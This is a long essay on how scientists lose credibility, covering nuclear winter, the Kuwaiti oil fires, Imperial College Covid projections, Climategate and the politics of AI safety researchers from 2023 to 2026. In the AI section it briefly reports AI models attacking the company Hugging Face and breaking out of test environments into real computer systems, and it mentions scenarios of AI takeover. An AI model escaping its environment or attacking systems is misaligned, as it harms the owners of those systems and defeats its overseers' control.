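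The claim is much weaker for the rest. Kennedy was attacking vaccines long before Covid-19, and he joined the government after abandoning his presidential campaign to endorse Trump. The NIH began cancelling grants before Bhattacharya took office, and most of the cancelled work had nothing to do with lockdowns or masks. For 2026 the administration proposed cutting the NIH's budget by about 40%, but it also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, which had given no advice on the pandemic, by more than half. Trump had already tried to cut the NIH by nearly a fifth in 2017, before the pandemic, and Congress refused both times.

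A collapse in public trust does not explain the changes either, because confidence in scientists in the Pew series was about the same in October 2025 as in 2016. The scientists lost access because a few powerful people wanted them gone, as happened with Nixon and his science advisers. Experts' conduct during the pandemic gave those people a justification that many voters found convincing, and supplied some of the scientists' replacements.

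## Failed predictions, overstated claims and exposed errors

Scientists also lose credibility by being wrong, or by seeming to be. Audiences often treat a failed forecast, an untested projection and a plain mistake as the same fault. In 1991 the astronomer Carl Sagan predicted that smoke from burning oil wells could cause famine in South Asia, and he was wrong. In 2020 Imperial College projected 510,000 British deaths from Covid-19 if nobody changed their behaviour. People did change their behaviour, so the projection was never tested. The IPCC's claim that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035 was a mistake with no research behind it.

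### Nuclear winter

On 23 December 1983 the journal Science published *Nuclear winter*, by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan. They applied models of volcanic eruptions to nuclear war and predicted that sooty smoke from burning cities would absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere, leaving the ground dark and cold. In many of their simulated wars of several thousand megatons, land temperatures fell to between −15°C and −25°C. They called these results "necessarily imprecise".

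The public had heard about the theory almost two months earlier. Sagan's *Nuclear Winter* (1983) described it to readers of Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, and the findings were announced at a conference in Washington on 31 October. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), in the libertarian magazine Reason, pointed out that the first paper in a scientific journal came later. However, the findings had already received some scrutiny, because almost 100 scientists had discussed them in detail at a meeting in April.

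In his Foreign Affairs essay *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) also tied the findings to a policy, drawing the "apparently inescapable conclusion" that the superpowers must quickly cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time. But the Defense Department, which Congress had ordered to review the research, reached a different conclusion. Its 1985 report argued that the possible effects on climate only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which to the department meant maintaining deterrence.

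Better models soon gave milder results. The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds, seasons and the warmth of the oceans. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) used a three-dimensional model and expected northern summers to cool by about 10°C, compared with the 30°C or more implied by the earlier figures. They thought human extinction very unlikely, but a summer that much colder could still ruin harvests across the Northern Hemisphere. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), the large studies of the later 1980s softened the most extreme predictions but supported the general finding that a major war would cause catastrophic cooling.

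Critics treated the revision as a refutation. In a Wall Street Journal article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead. The article opened by quoting Sagan's own essay, which said that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims.

Some critics were hard to dismiss as hawks. George Rathjens had opposed the Safeguard missile defence in 1969, and Sagan thanked him, among others, for discussing or reviewing his essay. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes Rathjens calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that other scientists resented Sagan for using his fame for advocacy. In 1992 members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against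 electing him, probably for mixed reasons. Two years later the academy gave him a medal for public service.

Officials also stopped paying attention to the theory. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) attributes this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals, the difficulty of settling the science and the "problematic mixture of science and politics". The end of the Cold War does seem to be the main cause, because interest in most questions about nuclear war fell after 1991, including questions that no scientist had campaigned on.

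### The Kuwaiti oil fires

In January 1991, as Iraqi forces began burning Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan appeared on the television programme Nightline. Discover (1992) reports that he compared the likely effects to the Tambora eruption of 1815, which caused crop failures in North America and Europe the next year. He said starvation, especially in South Asia, "seems to be in the cards". The fear was that smoke would cool the Tibetan plateau, whose summer heating draws in the monsoon rains.

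The wells burned until November. Temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes as much as 20°F below normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record, but the monsoon did not fail. The Dallas Morning News article *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) explains that the smoke never rose above three or four miles, and would have needed to reach seven or eight to cause a nuclear winter. Sagan's colleagues had expected black soot to absorb sunlight, warm up and rise higher. The soot was about half as dark as expected. It also mixed with water, so rain probably washed it out sooner.

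Other scientists made more accurate predictions. Richard Small, at a Californian research company, predicted that most of the smoke would rise only about two miles, and British and German teams expected local cooling and a normal monsoon. The failure therefore belonged mainly to Sagan and his collaborators, not to climate modellers as a whole. Turco, one of those collaborators, blamed television. "It seems as if all the contingencies get dropped out," he told Discover, adding that a scientist gets "saddled with one prediction".

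The Kuwaiti fires were a poor test of nuclear winter. They produced less than 1% of the smoke of a full-scale nuclear war, and Turco called comparisons between the two irrelevant. But Sagan had written in the Los Angeles Times that the smoke might demonstrate the theory, which made it hard for him to reject the test afterwards. The fires also provided evidence against some of the team's assumptions about how smoke behaves. Fred Singer, a physicist who had debated Sagan on Nightline and became a prominent sceptic about global warming, went much further. He cited the smoke when he dismissed nuclear winter as "politics disguised as science" in an article for the Independent Institute.

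### What scientists now think about nuclear winter

Researchers returned to the subject in 2007, with studies of a possible war between India and Pakistan. Most found that even a regional war would affect the global climate, but a study at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, found negligible effects.

Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. Studies largely agree that if fires put enough soot into the stratosphere, it would stay there for years and cool the planet. They disagree about how much soot would get there, since that depends on what there is to burn in modern cities, whether separate fires merge into firestorms and how much the rain removes. The review committee noted that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of warheads, far more than countries now have,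 while its own largest scenario has 2,000.

Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly do not. He suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their predictions, though the university scientists have political commitments too. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Toon, one of the 1983 authors, still thinks the danger is enormous. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces his October 2026 lecture at Stanford, says that famine after a nuclear war could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, but calls such deaths "difficult to predict".

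The temperatures predicted in 1983 were too extreme for the wars described, and the 1991 forecast was wrong, but the theory is still neither proved nor discredited.

### The Imperial College projections

*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March, projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if the government did nothing and people did not change their behaviour on their own. The report described this combination as unlikely. It assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, which in the model led to 81% of the population catching the virus. It also assumed that about 0.9% of those infected would die, which for a population of 65 million comes to a little under half a million deaths. The projection did not include any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

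The same report gave much lower figures for other policies.

| Policy | Projected deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Isolating cases, quarantining households and distancing the elderly, for a few months | About 250,000 |
| Isolating cases, quarantining households and distancing everyone | 85,000–98,000 |
| Isolating cases, distancing everyone and closing schools and universities | 12,000–53,000 |
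| All of the measures in the two rows above | 8,700–39,000 |

*From Ferguson and colleagues, for an initial rate of 2.4 infections per case. The last three rows cover two years, with distancing and closures switched on and off. The ranges depend on how many intensive-care cases trigger them.*

News reports soon dropped the condition about people changing their own behaviour and kept only the one about policy. NDTV wrote of an epidemic "with no mitigating measures at all" and Malaysiakini of one in which "no action" had been taken. Many people were already staying at home before the lockdown, so even without a lockdown Britain would probably have had fewer deaths than the headline figure.

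On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 with the restrictions then in place. That figure was within the range the report had given for strict measures nine days earlier, while its figure of half a million had always assumed that Britain did nothing. Some commentators nevertheless reported that he had cut his forecast from half a million. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, traced the claim to an article that did not support it.

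The lower number was the real forecast, and it was wrong. The official count of deaths passed 20,000 about a month later, and more than 150,000 people in the United Kingdom died of Covid-19 in the first two years. Critics who wanted to show that Ferguson could be badly mistaken had a better example in his optimism in March, but they mostly attacked the 510,000. Nobody could check that total, but they could check parts of the estimate, such as the death rate among infected people, which an Imperial survey of antibodies in England that summer also put at about 0.9%.

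The report deserves criticism instead for concluding that suppressing the epidemic was "the only viable strategy at the current time", even though it said that it did not consider the ethical or economic implications of either main strategy. Its evidence showed that milder measures would leave hospitals with at least eight times as many critical patients as they had beds for. Ministers should have been the ones to judge whether that made a policy unviable, whatever the consequences of the alternative, even if most of them would have agreed that it did.

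### The climate emails

In November 2009, shortly before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and posted more than a thousand emails and other documents online. In the most quoted email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline".

The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings. Researchers use the width and density of the rings to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers. After about 1960, some of these records show cooling, although thermometers show warming. For the cover of a 1999 report, Jones had replaced the later part of the tree-ring record with thermometer readings. Climate scientists had discussed the mismatch openly in journals, but readers could not see it in the cover graph.

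Several inquiries followed. The main British one, led by the retired civil servant Muir Russell, found in July 2010 that the scientists' honesty and rigour were not in doubt. It also called the 1999 graph misleading and criticised a consistent failure to be open, particularly in answering freedom of information requests. Jones had asked colleagues to delete emails about an IPCC report. Pennsylvania State University cleared Michael Mann, who had corresponded with Jones, of all four charges against him.

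The scientists had therefore not invented global warming, despite their opponents' claims, but some of them had tried to keep critics from seeing their work. Jones stepped down during the inquiry, received death threats and said he had thought of suicide. Senator James Inhofe asked for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) measured Climategate's effect on Americans by surveying 2,164 adults in autumn 2008 and a different sample of 1,001 around New Year 2010. Between the two surveys, trust in scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by nine points, to 74%, and the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%.

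Only about a quarter of Americans had followed the story of the emails. Of these, 53% said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43% said it had made no difference and 5% said it had raised their trust. Among those who followed the story, 80% of conservatives reported less trust, compared with only 9% of liberals. A strongly individualistic outlook predicted a loss of trust even better than conservatism did.

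About 13% of all adults, then, said the emails had made them trust climate scientists less. That could explain the nine-point fall only if most of those people had trusted scientists beforehand. Many of them probably had not, since they held political views already associated with doubt about climate change. The survey also relied on people to explain why they had changed their minds. Leiserowitz and colleagues also point to other causes, including high unemployment and less news coverage of climate change, and polls had shown belief in global warming falling months before the emails appeared.

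The pollster Jon Krosnick thought the Climategate emails had hardly mattered and said that scientists were "overreacting", according to Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that climategate has had limited impact*. But ENN's *Confidence in Scientists Dropping as Result of "Climategate"* reports that Ralph Cicerone, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, said the loss of confidence was affecting other fields of research. The survey evidence fits a position between theirs, since conservatives did lose trust but the loss was small for the country as a whole. By May 2011, 76% of Americans trusted scientists on global warming, up two points from right after the emails appeared.

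### The glacier date and the 2010 review

The glacier error became news the same winter. The IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change included what The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* calls "an unsupported paragraph" about the Himalayas. It said the glaciers there were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued, but glaciers hundreds of metres thick cannot melt that fast. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which relied on a magazine interview with a glaciologist.

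The date was not in the summary that governments approve line by line, and it did not affect the report's main findings. The IPCC's response did more harm than the mistake. In November 2009 the Indian government published a paper that cast doubt on such rapid melting, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC withdrew the claim two months later.

The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, to review how the panel worked. In August 2010 it judged the process successful overall but found that the glacier authors had not dealt properly with reviewers' comments. It recommended that the IPCC:

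- give review editors more power to make authors answer comments;
- adopt a procedure for correcting errors after publication;
- flag sources that had not been through peer review;
- introduce a policy on conflicts of interest;
- stop attaching probabilities to statements too vague to test;
- limit its chair to a single assessment.

The IPCC adopted most of these changes over the next two years. The changes made a repeat of the glacier error less likely, but nobody has measured whether they restored any trust, and few members of the public are likely to have heard of them.

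### Why warnings are hard to score

If people act on a warning, they may prevent the harm. Chemists predicted severe damage to the ozone layer, governments banned the chemicals responsible, and most of the damage never came. Someone who ignored the chemistry could conclude that the chemists had exaggerated. But people whose predictions were wrong can also claim that their warnings averted disaster, so listeners need other evidence, such as what happened where nobody took precautions.

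An accurate warning of an unlikely event will also usually look like a false alarm, even if nobody acts on it. Suppose an expert correctly says that each of ten independent dams has a 10% chance of failing this year. Each dam has a 90% chance of holding, which would make her warning about it look alarmist. The chance that none of the ten fails is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Forecasters often score predictions by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table compares the expert with a rival who says no dam will ever fail.

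| Dams that fail | Chance of this | Expert's average score | Rival's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.01 | 0 |
| One | 39% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Two | 19% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Three or more | 7% | 0.25 or more | 0.30 or more |

The rival is wrong about every dam but still beats her about a third of the time. When she wins, she wins narrowly.

People also learn slowly from years without a disaster. If a listener thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 10% or 1%, then after seeing ten dams hold he would be only 72% confident in the lower figure. He would need to see 31 hold to be 95% sure. He would learn much more from a single failure, but the warning was meant to prevent one. For some dangers, there is no series of similar cases to learn from. Sagan wrote that nobody could verify the consequences of nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once".

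### What helped afterwards

Stating the assumptions helped Ferguson's defenders but did not prevent the misquotation. His report gave the conditions at the start of a paragraph and the figure of 510,000 deaths at the end, so reporters could easily quote the number without the conditions. Putting both in the same sentence, next to the much lower figure for strict measures, would have made that harder. Scientists have some control over how their findings are reported. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) cites a study of 462 university press releases on biomedical research in which a third or more exaggerated the findings, and newspapers repeated most of the exaggerations. Sobkowicz argues that repeated hype wears down trust in science as a whole. This is plausible, but the study did not measure trust.

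Correcting an error quickly has a short-term disadvantage. Thompson and Schneider's revision came within three years, and opponents of nuclear winter promptly used it. The IPCC's delay was worse, because it turned a copying mistake into a story about arrogance. Letting critics check the work may help more than correcting it quickly. After the emails, the physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the temperature records, rebuilt them with funding partly from a foundation linked to the oil industry. He confirmed the warming and announced in 2012 that he had changed his mind. National opinion stayed as divided as before, but sceptics could not accuse Muller of wanting that result.

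Publishing forecasts that others can score has the best record, and it can work even for conditional projections. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with observed temperatures. Ten matched, and the number rose to 14 after they corrected for the modellers' wrong guesses about future emissions, which depended more on policy and economics than on physics. This method distinguishes a bad model from a condition that did not come true, and it requires only that modellers state their conditions. Warnings about nuclear war or advanced AI can be scored this way only on the nearer-term predictions they rest on. Before the wells burned, Sagan's team could have published how high the smoke would have to rise, and how dark it would have to be, for the monsoon to fail. Its forecast would still have been wrong, but anyone could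 have seen which assumption was at fault.

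## AI safety researchers in politics, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and late 2026, AI safety researchers went from signing open letters to influencing bills in Congress, and they made an enemy of the American president. Opponents accused them of inventing or exaggerating the danger for money or to help a political party. Most Americans share the researchers' worries about AI, but pollsters have rarely asked whether people trust the researchers.

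### The 2023 letters and the safety institutes

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about large-scale risks, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, signed it. No laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers who study the harms of existing AI objected that the letter focused on imaginary systems while companies were already exploiting workers and taking people's data.

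Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, who had just left Google to talk freely about the danger. Unlike the atomic scientists' message in 1945, the statement proposed no remedy, which made it easy to sign. The executives' signatures made it news, but also gave critics a reason to suspect the warning was advertising.

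In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test new models. The American institute later signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Safety researchers now had official posts, but like those of Nixon's science advisers, these depended on the government in power. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months and gave no public reason (Collins 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

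### Fellowships, bills and campaign money

Other supporters of AI safety worked inside Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for technology specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its early money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's fellows were helping senators with AI policy. Critics told Politico that this network of funders and fellows was steering Congress towards distant dangers and towards rules that would suit the leading AI companies. Horizon said that it did not direct its fellows' work. The criticism continued, and in November 2025 the Washington Examiner ran an investigation into fellows whom a non-profit linked to effective altruism had placed in key government offices. Effective altruists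 try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider AI the most urgent problem.

Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since 1973, and the practice is not improper. But those fellows come from many fields. A senator whose only AI specialist came through one donor's programme might not notice which concerns that donor considers less important.

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass casualties. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety testing and might profit from the law, and he gave up his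 stake. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their size rather than by the risk of their uses. A year later he signed a narrower law, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Congress did less. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that more than 60 senators attended private forums on AI in 2023, which produced a framework but no law. One recent Congress had more than 150 AI bills before it and passed none of them.

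Both sides then began spending on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation. Supporters of regulation founded Public First, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to its campaign arm. This made the researchers' position more awkward, because an AI company was now paying to elect people who would regulate AI companies. Voters had to decide whether it was acting in the public interest or buying rules that suited it.

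### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, rather than on safety. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) explains that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making that decision alone.

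Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making sure it does what people want. As The Next Web points out, this was one person's estimate of an unprecedented event, and many serious researchers put the figure far lower.

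The Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hinton and several former OpenAI researchers had given similar warnings since 2023 with much less effect on Congress. According to The News International, Coxon succeeded because Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed what he said within hours. That probably helped, as did the events of the summer. In July OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Coxon's readers in September 2026 had therefore already seen smaller versions of what he feared, whereas Hinton in 2023 had been asking people to trust his judgement about the future.

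Politicians reacted within days. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had tried for a year to stop states from regulating AI, co-sponsored a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and fellow Republican John Thune. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that created catastrophic risks.

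On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

### The White House and the backlash

The administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months. In February Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, demanded unrestricted use of the company's models for every lawful purpose. In a statement reproduced in *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to seize a veto over military decisions. In June the White House used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

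On 14 September President Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he also suggested that the people asking for safeguards were the ones who had warned about climate change. A week later he compared them to people who had predicted "We'll all be dead", in remarks quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). He implied that AI companies could do harm when he boasted of having already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, but he held that a strong president was the only safeguard AI needed.

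Trump's allies had already made much of this argument. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, had described the warnings as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his co-hosts on the All-In podcast had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections.

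In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading these attacks. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and pick out dozens of accounts. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine existed before Coxon resigned, and all rose sharply immediately afterward. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to an overlapping group with ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and other political groups close to the industry. Other heavy posters, including a few on the left who dismissed the fears as company hype, had no known ties to the industry.

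Johnston belongs to the movement under attack, since he runs the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. His method provides good evidence that people with money or power at stake joined the attacks loudly. It provides weaker evidence of coordination, because everyone was reacting to the same news and would have posted at the same time anyway. Searching for the attacks also finds the people who make them most often, who may not be typical of the people who believe them. Johnston accepts that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI too, and a similar search for their slogans might well find an overlapping group there.

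### Accusations about money

The most detailed accusation concerns who pays for AI safety. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that the researcher Parker Thayer examined the accounts that spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes. Thayer found that many belonged to people who warn of extinction, and argued that they shared some funders with the AI companies. He named Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is partly funded by the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. Both Moskovitz and Tallinn have invested in Anthropic. Thayer called the posts the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion".

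Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, describes a self-reinforcing cycle in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026): AI companies commission safety tests, non-profits publicise the alarming results, philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover them, and the fear increases demand for more testers. The group singles out METR, a non-profit that tests how capable AI models are, as Anthropic's favourite evaluator. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

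The facts about the money seem mostly right. Moskovitz and Tallinn would say they invested to help steer a more responsible company, and that may be true, but a researcher who lives on their grants still depends on people who gain when Anthropic does well. But Thayer's evidence doesn't show that anyone planned or paid for Coxon's resignation. People who had been warning of extinction for years would naturally repost an insider who agreed with them. Coxon also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had given up his Anthropic shares to leave, which makes it less likely that he was trying to profit from the company's publicity.

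### Hype and regulatory capture

Many people on the left share the suspicion, for different reasons. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Talking Points Memo editor Josh Marshall finds it bizarre that the AI industry calls its product essential and inevitable but also says it may kill everyone. One explanation is that the warnings are hype, because they imply that AI must also be capable of ordinary work such as accounting. Another is that they distract people from present harms such as plagiarism.

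The most common explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. In this account, Anthropic and OpenAI want safety rules that are too expensive for any new competitor to follow. Musk, who owns a rival company, wrote that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been laid long ago. Within days, however, he joined the calls for more oversight. In Reason, Matthew Petti makes a similar argument without assuming that anyone is lying. He thinks that company researchers and their critics both hold an almost religious belief in superintelligence, and that their sincere fear is leading them to hand the technology to an unaccountable monopoly.

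Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for more than a decade, replied to these theories in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He also lists people who gave up money to speak. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

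Alexander's second argument is that the companies' leaders had these fears before they had companies. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence, and in 2017 he said on a podcast that he hoped AI laboratories could learn to cooperate on safety. Alexander adds that the corporate plots people describe would be incredibly stupid.

This is a good answer to the claim that the companies invented the danger to sell software. It doesn't fully answer Petti, because a sincere person can still support rules that happen to protect his company. Holding a fear for a long time doesn't make someone impartial either, since listeners in Morris's model also discount an adviser who was certain from the start. The survey may also be biased, because AI Impacts, which ran it, has received grants from Moskovitz's foundation, and researchers who worry about AI may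 be likelier to respond. But *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a different survey also wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

The companies' behaviour is the best evidence on regulatory capture, and it is mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which they probably would not have done if they had wanted any safety law that might shut out competitors. They might still want a weaker federal law that replaced stricter state ones. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right that the rules would bankrupt the companies, his allies are wrong to say that the companies want them for profit.

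Opponents of regulation also have interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. Nvidia sells them chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was speaking to an audience with Trump on the phone when he called the alarm excessive. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Almost everyone who understands the technology well could gain or lose money or reputation from it, so ignoring every expert with an interest would leave few to consult.

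### Partisan experts

Foundation for Freedom Online also says that AI safety is a refuge for people who used to police speech on social media. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI programme on involving the public in decisions about AI. In 2021 he had suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Trump's account without banning him, such as delaying his posts for a week. The foundation claims that "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" is moving from one kind of control to another.

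Ovadya's views on Facebook have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and he is one of thousands of people in the field. But the accusation may be effective because it links AI safety to a grievance many conservatives already have from the pandemic. Supporters of regulation have used the same grievance. The campaign group Humans First, whose leader Amy Kremer helped organise Trump's rally on 6 January 2021, complained in a press release that the billionaires who had "silenced anyone who questioned the COVID narrative" now wanted to build dangerous AI without restraint.

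Humans First also has trouble being trusted. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that it grew out of a project set up by the Center for AI Safety. Sacks accused it of being a front for effective altruists who wanted to turn conservatives against the AI industry. By Heninger's account, environmentalists failed to build alliances with Republicans in the 1990s, and AI safety groups have at least tried. But an alliance that looks like an outside group's project is easy for opponents to attack, even if its members are sincere.

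### Forecasts

Critics also say that the field's predictions are unreliable. Petti mainly criticizes *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios that Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the darker one, AI replaces humanity. Petti argues that the scenarios depend on questionable assumptions, including that AI can outdo people at every kind of task, that its self-improvement can accelerate out of control, and that greater intelligence would be enough to overcome human resistance.

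In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an account of how AI might develop up to 2026, which helped his reputation because many readers later thought it had held up well. *AI 2027* brought his group much more attention but made the group easier to attack. After publishing it, the group moved its expected dates later, and critics took this as a retreat. In November 2026 the group moved the dates earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development a great deal.

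A good forecaster should change a forecast when the evidence changes, but people who see only the headlines may conclude that the group says whatever is convenient. Publicly scoring its older forecasts would help, though even a perfect record of predicting what AI can do would not show that a more intelligent system could defeat human resistance.

Hubinger's estimate is even harder to judge. Like the expert who warned about the dams, he will probably seem alarmist in 2036 even if his estimate is right.

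### What people think of AI scientists

The most careful measurement of trust comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which asked national samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 American adults the same 13 questions about different kinds of scientist. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that people thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general.

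| | AI scientists (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) | All scientists (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all questions | 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.85 |

*Average scores from 1 to 5, from Walter and colleagues. Higher scores are more favourable. The last row is a difference between two averages.*

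AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, but opinions of them depended much less on politics. Whether someone was liberal or conservative explained 31% of the variation in opinions of climate scientists, and only 2% for AI scientists in 2025. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' opinions of AI scientists was 0.48 in 2024 and had narrowed by 2025.

These results do not show that people distrust AI safety researchers, because the questions were about AI scientists in general, and most respondents probably thought of those who build the technology. Someone who believed Hinton's warnings might well have given AI scientists a low score for unintended consequences. The last survey also took place in February 2025, 19 months before Trump called the danger a hoax.

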